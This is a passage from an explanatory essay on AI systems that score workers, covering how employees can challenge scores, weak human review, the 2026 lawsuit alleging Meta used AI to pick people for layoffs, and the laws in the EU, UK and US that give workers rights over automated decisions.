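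Records of prompts, drafts and edits could help an employer separate a worker's contribution from the tool's. But once those records affect pay, workers have a reason to game them too. An employee who gets credit for several drafts can finish the final one, then ask a chatbot to write an earlier one. Detailed records can also expose private information, as Meta's suspended tracking programme did.

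It might be better not to score the records, and to open them only for an audit or a dispute. The auditor could also ask the employee to explain a decision in the work, which is a small version of the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI developers. This takes longer than reading a score, and confident speakers may do better than they deserve, but an employee can't easily use a chatbot to answer follow-up questions in person.

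### What a worker needs to challenge a score

Suppose Ana gets 78 percent for a chat and thinks it should be higher. To challenge the score, she needs several things:

- She has to know that an AI scored the chat and whether the score affected her bonus.
- She needs the transcript, the rubric and the answer to each question. She can't do much with "78 percent", but she can dispute "did not restate the customer's problem" by pointing to the line where she did.
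- She needs enough time before the bonus becomes final.
- She needs a reviewer who understands the work and can change both the score and the pay that depends on it.

These would help her with a mistake about one chat but not with a systematic bias. If a grader takes off a few points for a certain accent, each deduction may look reasonable. The bias would show up only if someone compared many agents' scores or tested the grader with altered transcripts. A union could ask for such tests on behalf of its members, preferably before the employer starts using the system. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt a system.

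Human review helps only if the reviewer checks the score. Suppose 10 percent of an AI's ratings are wrong. A manager who judges every case independently and corrects 80 percent of the errors would leave 2 percent wrong. A manager who checks only one case in 20 with the same care, and approves the rest, would leave 9.6 percent wrong. Both could truthfully say that a human had approved every rating. The second manager's approval could even be worse for workers than no review, because a manager's signature makes a rating look more trustworthy.

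An employer can test its reviewers by planting ratings it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct. It can also have them write down their own rating before they see the AI's. Managers need enough time to review ratings this way, which is a problem for anyone responsible for 50 people.

Appeals also reveal only some of a grader's mistakes, because workers don't appeal scores that are too high. If managers correct only the errors that workers complain about, average scores will gradually rise, and the people who complain most will gain most. Random audits find scores that are too high as well as too low. The audits that deter gaming can therefore also show how accurate the grader is, provided the auditors record the grader's errors as well as the workers'.

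### The lawsuit against Meta

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California. They were among about 8,000 people Meta had selected for layoffs. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that all 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. They were still employed when they sued, but their jobs were due to start ending on 22 July.

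The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta allege that the company used a group of AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), the complaint names an in-house assistant called Metamate, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, dashboards of token use, AI-assisted performance reviews, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, browsing and email.

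The complaint mainly alleges that Meta didn't adjust these measures for people on leave. If a measure counts totals, someone who is away for 12 of 26 weeks and otherwise uses AI at the same weekly rate as her colleagues will have a total 46 percent below theirs. Dividing by the weeks worked would remove that gap, but it wouldn't help someone whose disability slows her down while she is at work. The complaint also argues that recording absence as poor performance harms women more, since they take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

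Meta denies this. Linh Doan, one of its human-resources directors, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose people using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. Doan also said that AI made none of the selections and that leave and disability played no part in them.

Even if that is accurate, it doesn't explain how managers arrived at the past performance ratings. AI usage data could have influenced a rating months before a person used that rating to choose whom to lay off. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government before this case that if the input to an evaluation is flawed, every later decision "inherits that bias". Nobody has established that this happened at Meta.

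In July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions", meaning that the claims deserve examination, but he did not find that Meta had discriminated. He also thought that arbitration, a private process for settling disputes, could later compensate the workers for most of what they stood to lose. The exception was four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored work visas, who might have to leave the country. The judge ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

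The workers then sought a longer-lasting order. On 24 August, Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick was unlikely to grant it. The judge said the evidence so far did not persuade him that the workers would probably win. He thought their claims were likely better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. In opposing the order, Meta said the workers had already filed individual arbitration cases, as quoted in MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). As of Miller's report, the court had not decided whether AI selected anyone.

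The case shows how hard it is to challenge a score without seeing the records. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) reports that the judge wrote of the plaintiffs, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Most American workers have signed arbitration agreements like theirs. Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who obtains proof that a system is biased may be unable to share it with colleagues. This makes it a poor way to uncover a bias that affects thousands of people, though it may be faster and cheaper than court, as companies say, for a dispute about one person's pay.

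### What the law requires

Several laws give workers some of what they need to challenge a score. The table gives the main ones as of December 2026.

| Law | What it gives workers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| **EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22** | Limits on significant decisions made solely by software, with a right to human review in the main cases where the law allows them | May 2018 |
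| **EU AI Act, rules on employment** | Notice that the employer uses such a system, human oversight, and an explanation of significant decisions | December 2027 |
| **EU Platform Work Directive** | For platform workers, explanations, human review, and a human decision before an account closes | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| **UK data protection law, as amended in 2025** | Information about significant automated decisions, and a right to contest them and get human review | February 2026 |
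| **California civil rights rules** | Protection from automated systems that discriminate, and a duty on employers to keep records for four years | October 2025 |
| **California privacy rules** | Notice and information about automated decisions on matters such as pay and promotion, with a limited right to opt out | January 2027 |
| **Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended** | Notice of AI use, and protection from AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as promotion and dismissal | January 2026 |

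Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can argue that it doesn't apply when a manager approves every rating. That argument is weaker if the manager approves ratings without reviewing them, because the manager then has no real influence on the outcome. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case wasn't about employment, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI grader whose scores largely determine bonuses.

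The AI Act goes further because it also covers systems that only support a human decision. It treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk and requires the people overseeing it to have the competence and authority to overrule it. But as Pannini and Benassi note, the oversight duty doesn't apply until December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a grader that judges tone only from the words in a transcript.

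The Platform Work Directive is more specific about appeals and requires platforms to answer a request for review within two weeks. It would help a courier after an app closed their account, but not Ana, who is an ordinary employee. Britain has no law specifically about AI and leaves it largely to existing regulators, so British call-centre staff depend mainly on data protection, equality and employment law.

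In the United States, the most important protection is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is older than any of the AI rules. Under the act, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the job doesn't require it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. President Trump's administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still bring their own, as Ortutay and Olson point out. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* connects the Meta case with California's rules on automated systems that have a disparate impact. New York City also requires independent bias audits of some automated tools for hiring and promotion. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

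### Does the law cover a worker's choice of AI tool?

None of these laws specifically addresses a score that depends on which AI tool a worker used. Suppose two agents solve the same problems equally well, but one gets more points because the grader rates her chatbot's style more highly. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex, race and disability, but not on their choice of chatbot.

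The other agent might have a case if the difference in tools follows a protected characteristic. A blind agent, for instance, may have to use an assistant that works with screen-reading software, even if the grader scores another assistant's style higher. Or an employer might give its best tool only to full-time staff, most of whom are men. The agent would then argue discrimination based on disability or sex, using the difference in tools as part of the evidence.

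A worker doesn't have to prove discrimination to use the rights to an explanation and to human review, so these rights could help more people. But she would first have to suspect that the tool had affected her score, and she might be told only that her reply lost a point for tone. Few workers could test the grader with reworded replies, so the employer or an outside auditor would have to do it.

Employers can remove differences in access by giving everyone the same assistant. Agents like Ana who rewrite its drafts could still lose points, unless a mixed panel of graders reduced that penalty.
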